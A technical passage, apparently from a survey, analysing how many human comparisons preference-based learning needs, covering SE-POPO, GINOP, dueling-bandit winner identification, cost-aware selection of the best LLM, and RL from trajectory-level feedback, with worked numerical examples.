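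POPO's guarantee is accordingly about win rates. Averaged over T rounds, its policies' win rate against the comparison policy falls short of the optimal policy's by at most about √(d·log(N/δ)/T), where N is the number of reward functions under consideration. There is no κ in this bound. (The early-2025 text sets the weight α proportional to 1/√T. The proof needs a weight that grows like √T, because the likelihood is a sum over all past answers.)

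To get back to rewards, SE-POPO relies on a lemma. Let y* be the best response to a prompt, y the learner's response and y′ the comparison policy's. If y is at most 1 unit better than y′, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20R · [ P(y* ≻ y′) − P(y ≻ y′) ].

The proof is short. Since y is at most 1 unit better than y′, it beats y′ at most 73.1% of the time, which is below 3/4. There are three cases:

- If y* beats y′ more than 4/5 of the time, the two win rates differ by at least 1/20. The right-hand side is then at least R, and no response can fall short by more than R.
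- If y beats y′ less than 9/20 of the time, the win rates again differ by at least 1/20, because y* wins at least half of its comparisons.
- Otherwise both win rates lie between 9/20 and 4/5. The logistic function is steep there, with a slope above 1/20, so a difference in reward is at most 20 times the difference in win rate.

Without the condition on y, the bound can fail. In the weak-baseline example with R = 5.5, the right-hand side would be 0.29, which is less than the true shortfall of 0.5.

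If the condition fails, y is already more than 1 unit better than the comparison policy's response, which is also progress. For example, if the comparison policy is 5 units below the best response, the best response beats it 99.3% of the time. A response whose win rate is within ten percentage points of that must be at least 2.1 units better than the comparison policy. POPO can therefore improve on a poor comparison policy by a fixed amount without resolving tiny differences between win rates near 100%. After about R runs, the comparison policy is within 1 unit of the best response on almost all prompts, and the lemma applies.

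The resulting guarantee is an ε-optimal policy after

Õ( d·R⁷·log(N/δ) / ε² )

comparisons. The high power of R comes from bookkeeping. The lemma contributes one factor of R to the error. The errors add up over R runs, which contributes a second. The third comes from the rare prompts where the comparison policy is still bad, since the loss there can be as large as R. An error proportional to R³/√T means R⁶/ε² comparisons in each run, and there are R runs.

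### How much SE-POPO improves on earlier results

Xie and colleagues asked in 2024 whether any algorithm of this kind could avoid a sample complexity exponential in the range of rewards, and suggested that this might be impossible. SE-POPO avoids it under the theorem's assumptions. The NeurIPS 2025 version, *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, also states that SE-POPO's sample complexity "dominates that of existing exploration algorithms".

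I think this needs a qualification about size.

Ignoring constants, R⁷ is larger than e^R for every R from 2 to about 21, and larger than e^(2R), the size of κ², until R is nearly 7. At R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million, e^R is about 22,000 and e^(2R) is about 490 million. The theorem establishes a growth rate, but for moderate R the formulas don't show that SE-POPO needs fewer comparisons than an algorithm whose requirement is proportional to κ.

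The theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d known features of the prompt and the two responses. This is hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry model, because if the reward is linear in some features, the preference probability is a logistic function of them, not a linear one. Both assumptions can easily hold if there is a separate feature for every pair of responses, but then d is enormous. An appendix replaces d with a more general measure of complexity, and the guarantee weakens as that measure grows. The 2022 regret bound of Chen, Zhong and colleagues also assumes linear preferences, and has no κ because it doesn't require converting probabilities back to rewards.

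The experiments trained a language model with 8 billion parameters for three iterations, using a reward model instead of a person to make the comparisons. On held-out prompts, the differences in win rate were small: 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO, which has a reward-based bonus, and 72.4% for iterative DPO, which trains the model directly on comparisons with no bonus. The results do not test the R⁷ bound, because the implementation drew both responses from the latest model instead of holding the comparison policy fixed for a whole run.

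A separate experiment on the choice of opponent is more informative. It used iterative DPO and changed only where the second response came from.

| Second response from | Iteration | Win rate against the initial model | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 2 | 86.95% | −3.35 |
| Initial model | 2 | 86.83% | −4.09 |
| Current model | 3 | 91.24% | −0.02 |
| Initial model | 3 | 89.44% | −2.63 |

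(The printed table reverses the last two rewards, which contradicts the accompanying text and the main results.) After the third iteration, the win rates differ by less than two percentage points, while the average rewards differ by 2.6. This is consistent with the weak-baseline calculation. Once a model has learned to beat a weak opponent, further training against that opponent does little to improve it, and this problem isn't visible in its win rate.

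### GINOP: κ outside the leading term

SE-POPO replaces its opponents on a schedule. An algorithm that chooses both options itself may not need a schedule, because as it learns, both choices approach the best option and therefore each other. Ben Yahmed and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in September 2026, again for a single step with a set of options, a class of possible reward functions and Bradley–Terry answers.

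Their algorithm, GINOP, fits a reward function f̂ to all past answers by maximum likelihood. It also keeps every other function that explains the answers nearly as well. For each pair of options, ω(x, x′) is the largest disagreement among the remaining functions about the difference in reward between x and x′. GINOP then plays the pair that maximises

f̂(x) + f̂(x′) + ω(x, x′).

The first two terms favour good options. The third favours pairs whose comparison would be informative, and it is zero when x = x′.

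With this rule, the regret in each round is at most ω(x, x′), as long as the true reward function f is among those remaining. To see why, let x* be the best option. By the definition of ω, x falls short of x* by at most f̂(x*) − f̂(x) + ω(x*, x). Since GINOP chose the pair (x, x′) over the pair (x*, x), this bound is at most f̂(x′) − f̂(x) + ω(x, x′). The same argument with x and x′ swapped shows that x′ falls short by at most f̂(x) − f̂(x′) + ω(x, x′). The regret is the average of the two shortfalls, so the estimates cancel and the bound is ω(x, x′).

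The remaining step is to bound how often ω can be large. The standard tool is the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. It is the length of the longest sequence of questions in which a learner that has fitted all the previous answers can still mispredict each new one. The original version measures the misprediction by squared error, and Bakhtiari and colleagues showed in 2025 that a version of this kind must grow with κ when a nonlinear link function is applied to a linear reward.

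GINOP's analysis uses a locally sensitive version. Let q*(z) be the true difference in reward for a question z. The question counts as new if some candidate function q satisfies two conditions:

- On all earlier questions together, q predicts the answers almost as well as the truth, with a total excess log-loss of at most ε².
- On z itself, σ′(q*(z)) · (q*(z) − q(z))² is greater than ε².

The new definition differs in the factor σ′(q*(z)). For small errors, the excess log-loss is also roughly proportional to this slope times the squared error, so both conditions now use the same scale. An error of half a unit on a lopsided question barely changes the predicted answer, and the definition gives it little weight. For rewards that are linear in d features, the new dimension is of order d, up to a logarithmic factor, and does not involve κ.

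Writing D for this dimension and N for the number of functions needed to approximate the class closely, the regret over T rounds is

Õ( √(4·T·D·log N) + κ·D²·log N ).

The 4 is one over the slope at zero, the point that corresponds to comparing the best option with itself. This is a first-order bound, meaning that its leading term depends on the slope at the optimum instead of the worst slope anywhere. The proof works because a lopsided pair must contain a poor option, so the round has high regret, and an algorithm with low regret can't have many such rounds. The total regret appears on both sides of an inequality, and solving for it moves κ into the second term.

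With linear rewards, the regret bound becomes d√T + κd³, up to logarithmic factors. The first term matches a lower bound of order d√T by Li and colleagues. Earlier algorithms for this problem had regret of order κd√T. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as learning from observed rewards.

That is true in the long run, but it may take a very large number of rounds. Ignoring constants, the second term is smaller only when T exceeds κ²d⁴. With d = 10, that takes about 900,000 rounds if rewards lie between −1 and 1, and about five trillion if they lie between −5 and 5. For identification, the average shortfall drops to ε after roughly d²/ε² + κd³/ε comparisons, so the κ term still dominates unless ε is below 1/(κd).

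In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than most of the other algorithms tested. The main exception was a phased algorithm for kernel-based rewards, which also avoids κ and had comparable regret. Because κ is at least 4 and the linear experiment used ten features, κd³ was at least 4,000, more than the number of rounds. The theorem therefore can't explain GINOP's advantage over 2,000 rounds, though the way GINOP picks its pairs might.

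It is also unclear whether the second term is necessary. SE-POPO gets through the early rounds without exponentially many comparisons by replacing opponents gradually, but only with linear preferences. For linear rewards, neither theorem combines GINOP's leading term with an early-round term that doesn't depend on κ. GINOP also has no efficient implementation for general classes of reward functions.

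### When the exponential cost is real

Both algorithms need to compare options that are close in reward. This may be impossible in a random environment, because the learner chooses policies but the person compares the trajectories those policies produce. Two policies with almost the same value can produce trajectories that are very far apart in reward.

Suppose a learner must choose between a safe action, which always leads to an outcome worth 0, and a risky action, which leads with equal probability to a good outcome worth 10 or a bad outcome. The bad outcome is worth either −9.5 or −10.5, and the learner doesn't know which. The risky action is worth 0.25 on average in the first case and −0.25 in the second, so it is better than the safe action only in the first.

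There are only three trajectories, and no two are close. The most useful comparison is between the safe outcome and the bad one. The person picks the bad outcome about 75 times in a million in the first case and 28 times in a million in the second. Telling the cases apart with 95% confidence takes about 230,000 answers, and neither a different choice of opponent nor a better proof can reduce that number much. The number grows exponentially as the outcomes become more extreme. In the limit, this becomes the indeterminacy that Wang and colleagues proved for link functions whose slope has no positive lower bound.

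Intermediate trajectories would greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed, even if no good policy produces them. With one outcome worth about −5, the learner could measure the distance in two steps of 5 units, using about 6,500 answers in total. With three evenly spaced intermediate outcomes, it would need about 2,500. The exponential growth in comparisons therefore depends on the gaps between the rewards of available trajectories as well as on the overall range of rewards. κ depends only on the range, so bounds that contain it can greatly overestimate the comparisons needed in environments with many intermediate outcomes.

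### Comparing single actions

Another way to avoid lopsided comparisons is to ask about smaller pieces of behaviour. Zhan and colleagues study a version of their algorithm REGIME in which a person sees one state and compares two possible actions by their advantages. An action's advantage is minus the reward lost by taking it now and behaving optimally afterwards, so the best action has advantage 0 and all others have negative advantages. The probability that the person prefers one action is again the logistic function of its advantage minus the other's.

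For each step of the episode, the algorithm looks for pairs of policies whose actions differ in ways that earlier questions have not covered. It runs one policy to reach a state, draws an action from each policy, and has a person say which is better. It then fits the advantages by maximum likelihood, assuming that they are linear in d known features, and outputs the policy that takes the action with the highest estimated advantage in every state. Zhan and colleagues assume in their analysis that the transition probabilities are known, but say that the algorithm could estimate them first.

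The number of comparisons still scales with the square of a curvature constant, but the constant is now about e^B, where B is the largest absolute advantage. B never exceeds the range of total rewards, and is much smaller if mistakes are easy to recover from. For the coffee robot with its rewards multiplied by ten, the worst mistake loses 2 units of reward, while whole trajectories differ by up to 7. The curvature constant therefore falls from about 1,100 to 9.5, and its square by a factor of about 13,000. The dependence on episode length also improves, from H⁵ to H³, counting the questions for all H steps.

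If a single wrong action can ruin the episode, B is about as large as the range of total rewards and the advantage disappears. In the example with the safe and risky actions, comparing the two actions directly would identify the better one after about 170 answers instead of 230,000, but only if the person already knows the outcomes and their odds. If people systematically misjudge such odds, more answers won't correct the error.

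## Finding the best of a finite set of candidates

A team with 16 language models, or a handful of trained policies, may only want to know which one people prefer. It has no environment to explore. It repeatedly shows a person one result from each of two candidates and records which one the person prefers, until it can identify the best of the K candidates with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the dueling bandit problem with identification as the goal, and each comparison is called a duel.

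Δ(i, j) is the probability that candidate i beats candidate j, minus 1/2. Most theorems in this area assume only that there is a Condorcet winner, a candidate that beats each of the others with probability above 1/2. They don't assume a reward function or link function, and they allow cycles among the other candidates, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

### Knockout tournaments

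An obvious method is a knockout tournament. Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, build their algorithm from such tournaments. Candidates meet in pairs, each pair duels until the result is statistically clear, and the winners go on to the next round. The Condorcet winner takes part in only about log₂ K of the K − 1 pairings, and those are the only ones that have to come out right, so cycles among the losers do no harm. Most pairings happen in the early rounds. The algorithm therefore accepts a larger chance of error there and becomes stricter later, when few pairings remain. The expected number of duels is at most of order

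(K/Δ_min²) · ( log(1/δ) + log(1/Δ_min) ),

where Δ_min is the smallest gap between any two candidates. If all the gaps are equal, every algorithm needs at least on the order of K·log(1/δ)/Δ_min² duels, so the tournament is close to optimal.

A tournament that runs each match until there is a clear winner does badly when the gaps between candidates differ. A match between two mediocre candidates that are almost equally good can take an enormous number of duels, even though it doesn't matter which is better. If they are exactly equal, the match will probably never end.

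### Checking the winner against everyone

A more refined budget counts only the duels of the Condorcet winner w:

H_cw = log(1/δ) · Σ 1/Δ(w, i)²,

where the sum runs over all the losers i. Each term is the cost of comparing two options, apart from a constant.

Suppose there are 16 candidates. The winner W is ahead of 14 of them by 0.2, so it wins 70% of those duels. It is ahead of the last one, a rival R, by only 0.01. With δ = 0.05, log(1/δ) is about 3, and

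H_cw ≈ 3 × (14/0.2² + 1/0.01²) = 3 × (350 + 10,000) ≈ 31,000.

About 97% of this budget goes into the duel between W and R.

The learner doesn't know at the start which candidate is the winner, so it is not obvious that H_cw duels are enough. Ren, Liu and Shroff showed in 2020 that they are, up to logarithmic factors, when the candidates have a consistent order and fairly regular gaps. In *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games*, Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023) removed those conditions.

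The MidSearch algorithm keeps a list of candidates and a list of opponents, both of which start with every candidate. For each opponent, it estimates roughly how well the median candidate does against that opponent. It picks the opponent against which the median candidate does worst, compares every remaining candidate with that opponent, and drops the worse half. It then cuts the list of opponents in the same way.

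The winner, W, survives each cut. Every other candidate loses to W, so the median result against W is below one half, and the median against the toughest opponent is at least as low. W wins more than half of its duels with any other opponent, so it is always in the better half. The method needs few duels because the number required to estimate a median doesn't grow with the number of candidates.

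### Ruling out the losers

Suppose R loses to a third candidate, T, by 0.3. Ignoring constants, about log(1/δ)/0.3² ≈ 33 duels between R and T are enough to establish this. A Condorcet winner never loses to anyone on average, so R cannot be the winner. If the learner knows that a winner exists, it doesn't need to compare W with R, which would have taken 30,000 duels.

*Identification of the Generalized Condorcet Winner in Multi-dueling Bandits* (Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2021) gives the relevant lower bound. For duels, it requires about log(1/δ)/g² comparisons for each loser, where g is the largest margin by which that candidate loses to any other. In the example, if T's win over R is the only defeat by a margin larger than 0.2, the bound is about 1,080 comparisons in total. Maiti and colleagues cite this theorem as a lower bound of order H_cw, which is correct only if every loser's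 worst defeat is against the winner.

This condition holds under the Bradley–Terry model. The candidate with the highest reward beats each loser by a larger margin than any other candidate does, so H_cw is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The example could not occur under that model, because a rival almost as good as W would beat T almost as often as W does. Certificates that need fewer comparisons therefore help only when people's choices don't fit a single reward scale.

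H_cw is also necessary if the learner cannot assume that a winner exists. It must then distinguish the example from a nearly identical problem in which R beats W by 0.01 and there is no Condorcet winner. In *Testification of Condorcet Winners in Dueling Bandits* (2021), Haddenhorst, Bengs and colleagues prove a lower bound of order H_cw for every algorithm that must name the winner if there is one and report that there is none otherwise. Maiti and colleagues' learner must also avoid naming a false winner, so its budget is nearly optimal for that stricter task.

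If a winner is certain to exist, an algorithm can do better by separating search from checking. The algorithm in Karnin's *Verification Based Solution for Structured MAB Problems* (2016) first searches, at moderate confidence, for the likely winner and a strong opponent for each loser. It then checks at confidence 1 − δ that each loser loses to its chosen opponent, and searches again if the check fails. Only the check has to be very reliable. As δ approaches zero, the check accounts for most of the duels, and the expected total matches the 2021 lower bound up to a constant. Karnin concludes that at very high confidence, finding the best candidate is as easy as verifying it.

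At ordinary confidence levels, the search can require far more duels than the check. The number it needs grows at least like K², since it may have to compare almost every pair. In the example, if all the pairs not mentioned so far are nearly tied, Karnin's bound is about 17,000 duels, ignoring constants and logarithms, and only 1,080 of those are for the check.

### Exploration and certification

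Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, work out how much searching is necessary. For each loser i, choose a number s_i, and let g_i be the size of that loser's s_i-th worst defeat. The bound has two parts:

certification = log(1/δ) · Σ 1/g_i²

exploration = K · Σ 1/(s_i g_i²) + K · log(1/δ) · max 1/(s_i g_i²)

The learner needs duels for exploration, which means finding an opponent that beats each losing candidate, and for certification, which means confirming those losses. If s_i of the K candidates beat candidate i by at least g_i, the learner has to try about K/s_i opponents before it finds one of them, and each trial takes about 1/g_i² duels. Setting s_i = 1 means searching for the opponent that beats i by the largest margin. That loss takes the fewest duels to confirm, but the opponent is often the hardest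 to find. A larger s_i makes the search easier, but the margin g_i is smaller, so the loss takes more duels to confirm.

Saad and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs at most the smaller of H_cw and the sum of the two parts, up to logarithmic factors. The bound uses the best choice of every s_i, and the algorithm doesn't need to know these numbers. In the example, the best choice is s_i = 1 throughout:

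| Cost | Calculation | Duels |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | 3 × (14/0.2² + 1/0.3²) | 1,080 |
| Exploration, all losers | 16 × (14/0.2² + 1/0.3²) | 5,780 |
| Exploration, hardest loser | 3 × 16/0.2² | 1,200 |
| Total | | about 8,000 |
| H_cw | 3 × (14/0.2² + 1/0.01²) | about 31,000 |

Most of the duels in the new budget go to finding the right opponents. The largest part of that search, the 5,780 duels in the second row, doesn't depend on δ, so extra confidence requires fairly few additional duels. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the total rises to about 16,000, while H_cw rises to 143,000.

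The theorem also hides logarithmic factors, including one to the sixth power, so the 8,000 is only good for comparing formulas.

### How the algorithm scores candidates

The algorithm, FC-CWI, starts with a guess T at the number of duels it will need. In each round, it scores every remaining candidate and drops the bottom eighth.

Half of a candidate's duels in a round go into finding its strongest opponent among all K candidates and measuring the margin between them. This margin counts against the candidate if it loses and counts as zero if it wins. The other half estimate how the candidate does against the tougher remaining opponents, at a point between the worst eighth and the worst quarter of its results. The candidate's score is the sum of the two numbers.

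In the example, W still beats its strongest opponent, R, so the margin counts as zero. W beats nearly every other candidate by 0.2, so it scores about 0.2. The ordinary losers score about −0.2 because they lose to W, and R scores about −0.3. R is therefore likely to be eliminated early, even though it nearly ties with W.

Without the second number, W's score would be close to zero, and small errors could put it below the score of a loser whose search had failed to find a strong opponent.

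FC-CWI stops if every candidate it dropped had a clearly negative score, or if the last remaining candidate clearly wins all its duels. Otherwise it doubles T and starts again.

In simulations with 64 candidates, FC-CWI needed fewer duels than MidSearch. Karnin's method was sometimes competitive at that size, but the number of duels it needed grew much faster as the number of candidates rose to 900. Saad and colleagues gave each method a fixed multiplier to make up for overly cautious constants, so the results are for practical versions of the algorithms rather than the exact ones in the theorems.

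### Why no algorithm can skip the search

The number of comparisons in the certification term with s_i = 1 is unavoidable on every problem with a Condorcet winner. The lower bound for exploration is weaker. Saad and colleagues prove that for any table of win probabilities without ties, and any algorithm that is reliable on all problems of this kind, one can rearrange the table so that the search takes many comparisons. The rearrangement keeps each loser's set of losing margins but changes which opponent each margin is against. An algorithm might happen to try the strong opponents early on one arrangement, but it cannot do so on all of them. Saad and colleagues combine the two lower bounds to show that the sum of certification and exploration is optimal in this worst-case sense, up to logarithmic factors.

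These exploration bounds limit the number of duels needed in all but a fraction δ of runs, while Karnin's bound limits the average number. The two can differ by a factor of up to K. Suppose an algorithm searches quickly, checks carefully and restarts after a failure. It restarts so rarely that restarts hardly affect the average. But a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ must also cover nearly all of the unlucky runs, which requires a much more reliable search.

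For instance, suppose that W beats 14 of the 16 candidates by 0.4 and the rival by only 0.01, and that the rival clearly loses only to T, by 0.05. For very small δ, the average number of comparisons is about 490·log(1/δ), and the high-probability number is about 6,900·log(1/δ), 14 times as many. The larger number matters more to someone with a fixed annotation budget.

### Choosing a language model when queries differ in price

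A response from a large language model can cost many times as much as one from a small model, so the cheapest set of duels may not be the smallest. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, give each model i a known price c_i per response and prove that the expected total cost is at least

log(1/(4δ)) · Σ min (c_i + c_j) / d(i, j).

The sum runs over the losers i, and the minimum over the models j that beat i. The term d(i, j) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between i's chance of beating j and a fair coin flip. It measures how informative a duel between i and j is, and for small gaps it is about 2Δ(i, j)². With equal prices, the formula reduces to the 2021 lower bound.

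Suppose a losing model costs 1 per response. One opponent costs 10 per response and beats it 80% of the time, and another costs 1 and beats it 70% of the time. Ruling out the losing model costs about 57·log(1/(4δ)) with the first opponent and 24·log(1/(4δ)) with the second, so the weaker opponent is cheaper to use.

The algorithm of Gharat and colleagues estimates the win probabilities, uses them to compute the ideal share of duels for each pair of models, and picks the pair furthest below its share. The number of duels it needs matches the lower bound as δ approaches zero, but this limit leaves out the duels needed for exploration. The algorithm also requires that each pair has had at least √t duels by time t. With 16 models there are 120 pairs, so this rule alone determines the first 14,400 duels. That is more than the total of 8,000 in the earlier example, although the 8,000 leaves out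 constants and logarithms.

Gharat and colleagues also provide some evidence that the weak assumptions in this area are useful. They examined several tables of human votes comparing language models, and each had a Condorcet winner. In Chatbot Arena votes on image tasks, the winner was Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp. Among the other models, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Such a cycle can appear by chance if the margins are small, but if it is real, no single reward scale fits the votes.

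### Picking a winner from a larger group

A person could also look at g candidates at once and name only the best. Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier study this version too. They assume that one candidate is the most likely winner of every group that contains it, and write h for the smallest lead, in win probability, of a group's favourite over the runner-up. In the worst case, the expected number of queries is at least of order

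K · log(1/δ) / (g·h²).

A simple tournament matches this up to logarithmic factors. People compare the candidates in one group until the favourite is clear. The favourite then stays in the group, and new candidates replace the others.

Larger groups usually save less effort than the formula suggests, because h shrinks as g grows and more candidates share the votes. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to groups by making each candidate's chance of winning proportional to a weight. Under this model, the lower bound has an extra factor of 1/g + h. If the best candidate has weight 1.2 and the others have weight 1, its lead h is 0.091 in pairs and 0.020 in groups of ten. Without constants and logarithms, the bound is about 36K queries for pairs and 31K for groups of ten. Groups of ten therefore save about 13% of the queries, but each person reads five times as many candidates per query.

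An experiment by Haddenhorst and colleagues also shows how much the formulas can leave out. With five candidates compared in groups of three, their tournament needed about 44,000 queries on average. PAC-Wrapper, an earlier algorithm with a better theoretical rate under the Plackett–Luce model, needed 1.6 billion.

Ranking all the candidates from such answers is harder than finding the best one. If every query shows the whole set and reveals only the winner, *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* proves that the worst-case expected number of queries is

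Ω( V/(P_min·ε²) · log(1/δ) ),

where P_min is the smallest probability that any candidate wins. The corresponding bound for full rankings is smaller by a factor of P_min. If the weakest candidate wins one query in a thousand, the bound is a thousand times larger, because the answers reveal almost nothing about the order at the bottom. A learner that only wants the best candidate doesn't need that order.

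### Why not list every policy

In principle, these algorithms could also solve sequential problems by treating each policy as a candidate, but the number of policies makes this impractical. A deterministic policy chooses one of A actions in each of S states at each of H steps, so there are A^(SH) deterministic policies. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, that is 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. Even with a perfect judge, every policy except the best must lose at least one duel, so finding the best would take at least 10⁶⁰ duels.

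The list would also contain many exact ties. The coffee robot has 2⁶ = 64 policies by this count, but they produce only six different behaviours, because most of them differ only in situations that never arise. Eight of the 64 are copies of the optimal policy and tie with each other, so the list has no Condorcet winner.

Even without the copies, the method would waste most of what the robot learns. If the robot spills the coffee by running in one episode, that is evidence about every policy in which it runs out of the kitchen, but an algorithm that treats policies as unrelated candidates uses the episode to evaluate only one of them.

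## Rewards that belong to whole trajectories

The coffee robot can use one episode to judge many policies partly because its reward is a sum over steps. People who judge finished trajectories may care about something more complicated than a sum, and in the worst case the learner can then do little better than try every trajectory.

### Sums, features and arbitrary functions

The simplest trajectory reward is a sum of per-step rewards that the person reveals only as a total. The coffee robot's owner judges the whole trip, but the reward comes from six numbers, one for each state-action pair. This lets the learner predict the rewards of trips it has never made. Suppose it knows that running without a spill and then walking is worth 1.0, walking twice is worth 0.8, and walking and then running is worth 0.6. Running twice without a spill must then be worth 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.8.

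A reward can also be linear in features of the trajectory:

r(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + … + w_dφ_d(τ).

The learner can compute the features φ and has to learn the d weights w. An owner might care about how full the cup is on arrival, how long the trip takes and how often the robot changes pace. A change of pace involves two consecutive actions, so a table of per-step rewards can't express it, but the learner still has only three weights to learn. Pacchiano and colleagues' 2021 regret bounds apply to rewards of this kind. Finding the best policy can be harder than with a sum of per-step rewards, because the robot may need to remember its previous action.

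The reward could also be an arbitrary function of the trajectory, so that knowing one trajectory's value doesn't help predict any other's. Such a function is still linear, with one feature per trajectory, but d is then enormous. With 20 steps, and one state and two actions per step, a sum of per-step rewards has at most 40 unknown numbers, while an arbitrary function has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

### A lock with a million combinations

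For example, a two-button lock might open only for one sequence of 20 presses. That sequence has reward 1 and every other sequence has reward 0. Each episode tests one sequence, and a failure rules out only that sequence. After 10,000 different attempts, the chance of having found the right one is below 1%. A 95% chance takes about 996,000 attempts. With A actions and H steps, the number of attempts needed grows like A^H, the rate that Zhang and colleagues give for trajectory rewards without further structure.

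Even an exact, noiseless score for the whole trajectory doesn't help, because it is 0 for every wrong sequence, however close that sequence is to the right one. Comparisons are worse. Between two wrong sequences the outcome is 50/50, and under the Bradley–Terry model the right sequence beats a wrong one only 73% of the time. With feedback on each step, such as a light showing which presses were correct, one episode would reveal the whole sequence.

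Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a version for a learner that only has a fixed dataset. The data contain n episodes of random button presses, each labelled with success or failure. For any learner there is a lock on which its expected shortfall is at least

¼ · (1 − n/2^(H−1)).

The proof compares two locks with different sequences. Unless the data include one of the two sequences, every label is a failure and the two locks produce identical datasets. To guarantee a shortfall below 1/8, the learner needs at least 2^(H−2) episodes, or about 262,000 for H = 20.

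### Learning from total scores

The problem is much easier when a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards at each step. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied a learner that receives this sum as a single score at the end of each episode. They argue that a person asked to score every moment of a car's drive might refuse or take too long, so asking for one score for the whole drive is more realistic.

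Each episode gives the learner one equation. If d̂(s, a) is the number of times the episode visited state s and took action a, then

score = Σ d̂(s, a) · r(s, a) + noise.

The learner knows the visit counts and the score, so it can estimate the SA unknown rewards by least squares. Choosing a policy means choosing a vector of average visit counts, which makes this a linear bandit, a well-studied problem in which the expected reward is linear in the learner's choice. When the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, it can't compute these averages exactly. Efroni and colleagues therefore fit the rewards to the observed counts, so errors in the transition estimates don't distort the reward estimates.

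With known transitions, choosing the policy with the highest plausible value gives regret Õ(SAH√K) over K episodes, but finding that policy is computationally hard. A more practical algorithm draws a plausible reward function at random and plans as if it were correct. It also handles unknown transitions, with regret Õ(S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K). Methods that simply make actions from high-scoring episodes more likely also learn from total scores alone, but Efroni and colleagues note that these methods can need exponentially many samples when exploration is hard.

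### Exploring with one label per episode

These bounds apply to small problems with a separate table entry for every state and action. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to large state spaces in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. (This group is separate from the two in earlier sections whose first author is also named Chen.) The reward is still a sum, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, but the learner represents it with a general class of functions.

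Their bound depends on the coverability of the environment:

C_cov = min over μ of max over π, h, s, a of d_h^π(s, a) / μ_h(s, a).

Here d_h^π(s, a) is the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h, and μ_h is any fixed distribution over states and actions at that step. Coverability is small if a single distribution at each step gives reasonable weight to every state-action pair that some policy is likely to visit. It is at most SA in a tabular problem, and it can stay small in some environments with infinitely many states. The learner doesn't need to know μ.

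In each round, the algorithm chooses a value function f and a reward function R together. It maximises

λ · f(start) − (Bellman error of f under R) − (squared error of R on the observed totals).

The first term favours optimistic explanations, in which some policy does very well. The Bellman error measures how far the value of each action is from its reward plus the value of what follows. The last term makes the per-step rewards add up to the observed totals. The learner then runs H episodes. In the h-th, it follows the best policy according to f for h steps and a fixed reference policy afterwards. Because these episodes switch policies at different steps, they help the learner identify which steps account for errors in the predicted total.

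It is important to choose f and R together. Chen and colleagues show this with a two-step problem in which only the second action matters:

| Reward function | Step 1 | Step 2, action a | Step 2, action b | Total with a | Total with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Suppose the learner has only tried action b. Both reward functions fit its data. If it settles on the false one before planning, it keeps choosing b and never sees evidence that the function is false. Its policy remains 0.01 below the best however long it runs. A learner that considers both functions sees that action a would earn 0.40 under the true one, so it tries a.

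If d measures the size of the function classes, the joint method finds an ε-optimal policy after

Õ( C_cov · d · H³ / ε² )

episodes. This is a factor of about H more than a comparable algorithm needs with per-step rewards. The theorem assumes that the classes contain the true functions and that a helper class contains the result of one step of planning from any candidate. Like the 2022 algorithm of Chen, Zhong and colleagues, the method requires an optimisation that nobody knows how to do efficiently in general. If the transitions are deterministic, a simpler version works without the helper class or a separate reward function, since the reward of a step is the difference between two consecutive values. Its bound has H⁴ in place of H³ and a slightly larger measure of coverage.

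The extension to comparisons replaces the squared error with the logistic log-loss and compares each episode with one from the reference policy. Since comparisons depend only on differences in reward, the algorithm also subtracts the estimated value of the reference policy from its optimistic term. The rate is the same apart from a constant of order e^(2β)/β², where β multiplies the reward in the Bradley–Terry model. This is the squared curvature constant after rescaling the rewards, and it is about 30 for β = 1 and about 3,500 for β = 5. It is hard to avoid because the reference policy is fixed, as in the earlier example of a weak baseline.

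### When one label per step is exponentially better

Other kinds of structure besides coverability can make learning feasible. With per-step feedback, a learner can succeed if the rewards depend on a modest number of features, even if the number of states and actions is huge. Chen and colleagues prove that learning under this condition can fail completely when the learner sees only the total reward for each trajectory.

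Their example has two steps and a hidden direction v in d dimensions. The first action is a choice of direction a from a long list, and the next state records that choice. The rewards are

- step 1: ⅓ · ( 1 + ⟨a, v⟩ + bonus ),
- step 2: ⅓ · ( 1 − ⟨a, v⟩ ),

where ⟨a, v⟩ measures how closely a points in the direction of v. The bonus is positive only if a = v, because the directions on the list are far enough apart. Adding the rewards cancels ⟨a, v⟩, so every wrong choice has an expected total of exactly 2/3. The right choice has a slightly higher one.

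A learner that sees only totals therefore faces another combination lock. The number of directions on the list can grow exponentially with the dimension d, and the spacing used in the proof allows about 600 million when d = 100. Finding a 0.1-optimal policy therefore takes exponentially many episodes in d. A learner that sees the second reward separately gets a noisy measurement of ⟨a, v⟩ from every attempt, so it can work out v from about d²/ε² episodes.

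This doesn't contradict the upper bound, because coverability is also very large here. Each first action leads to its own state, and no distribution can give substantial weight to all of them. The positive result for totals therefore applies to environments whose policies overlap enough in the states and actions they reach, and a simple formula for the reward is not enough on its own.

### Learning totals from a fixed dataset

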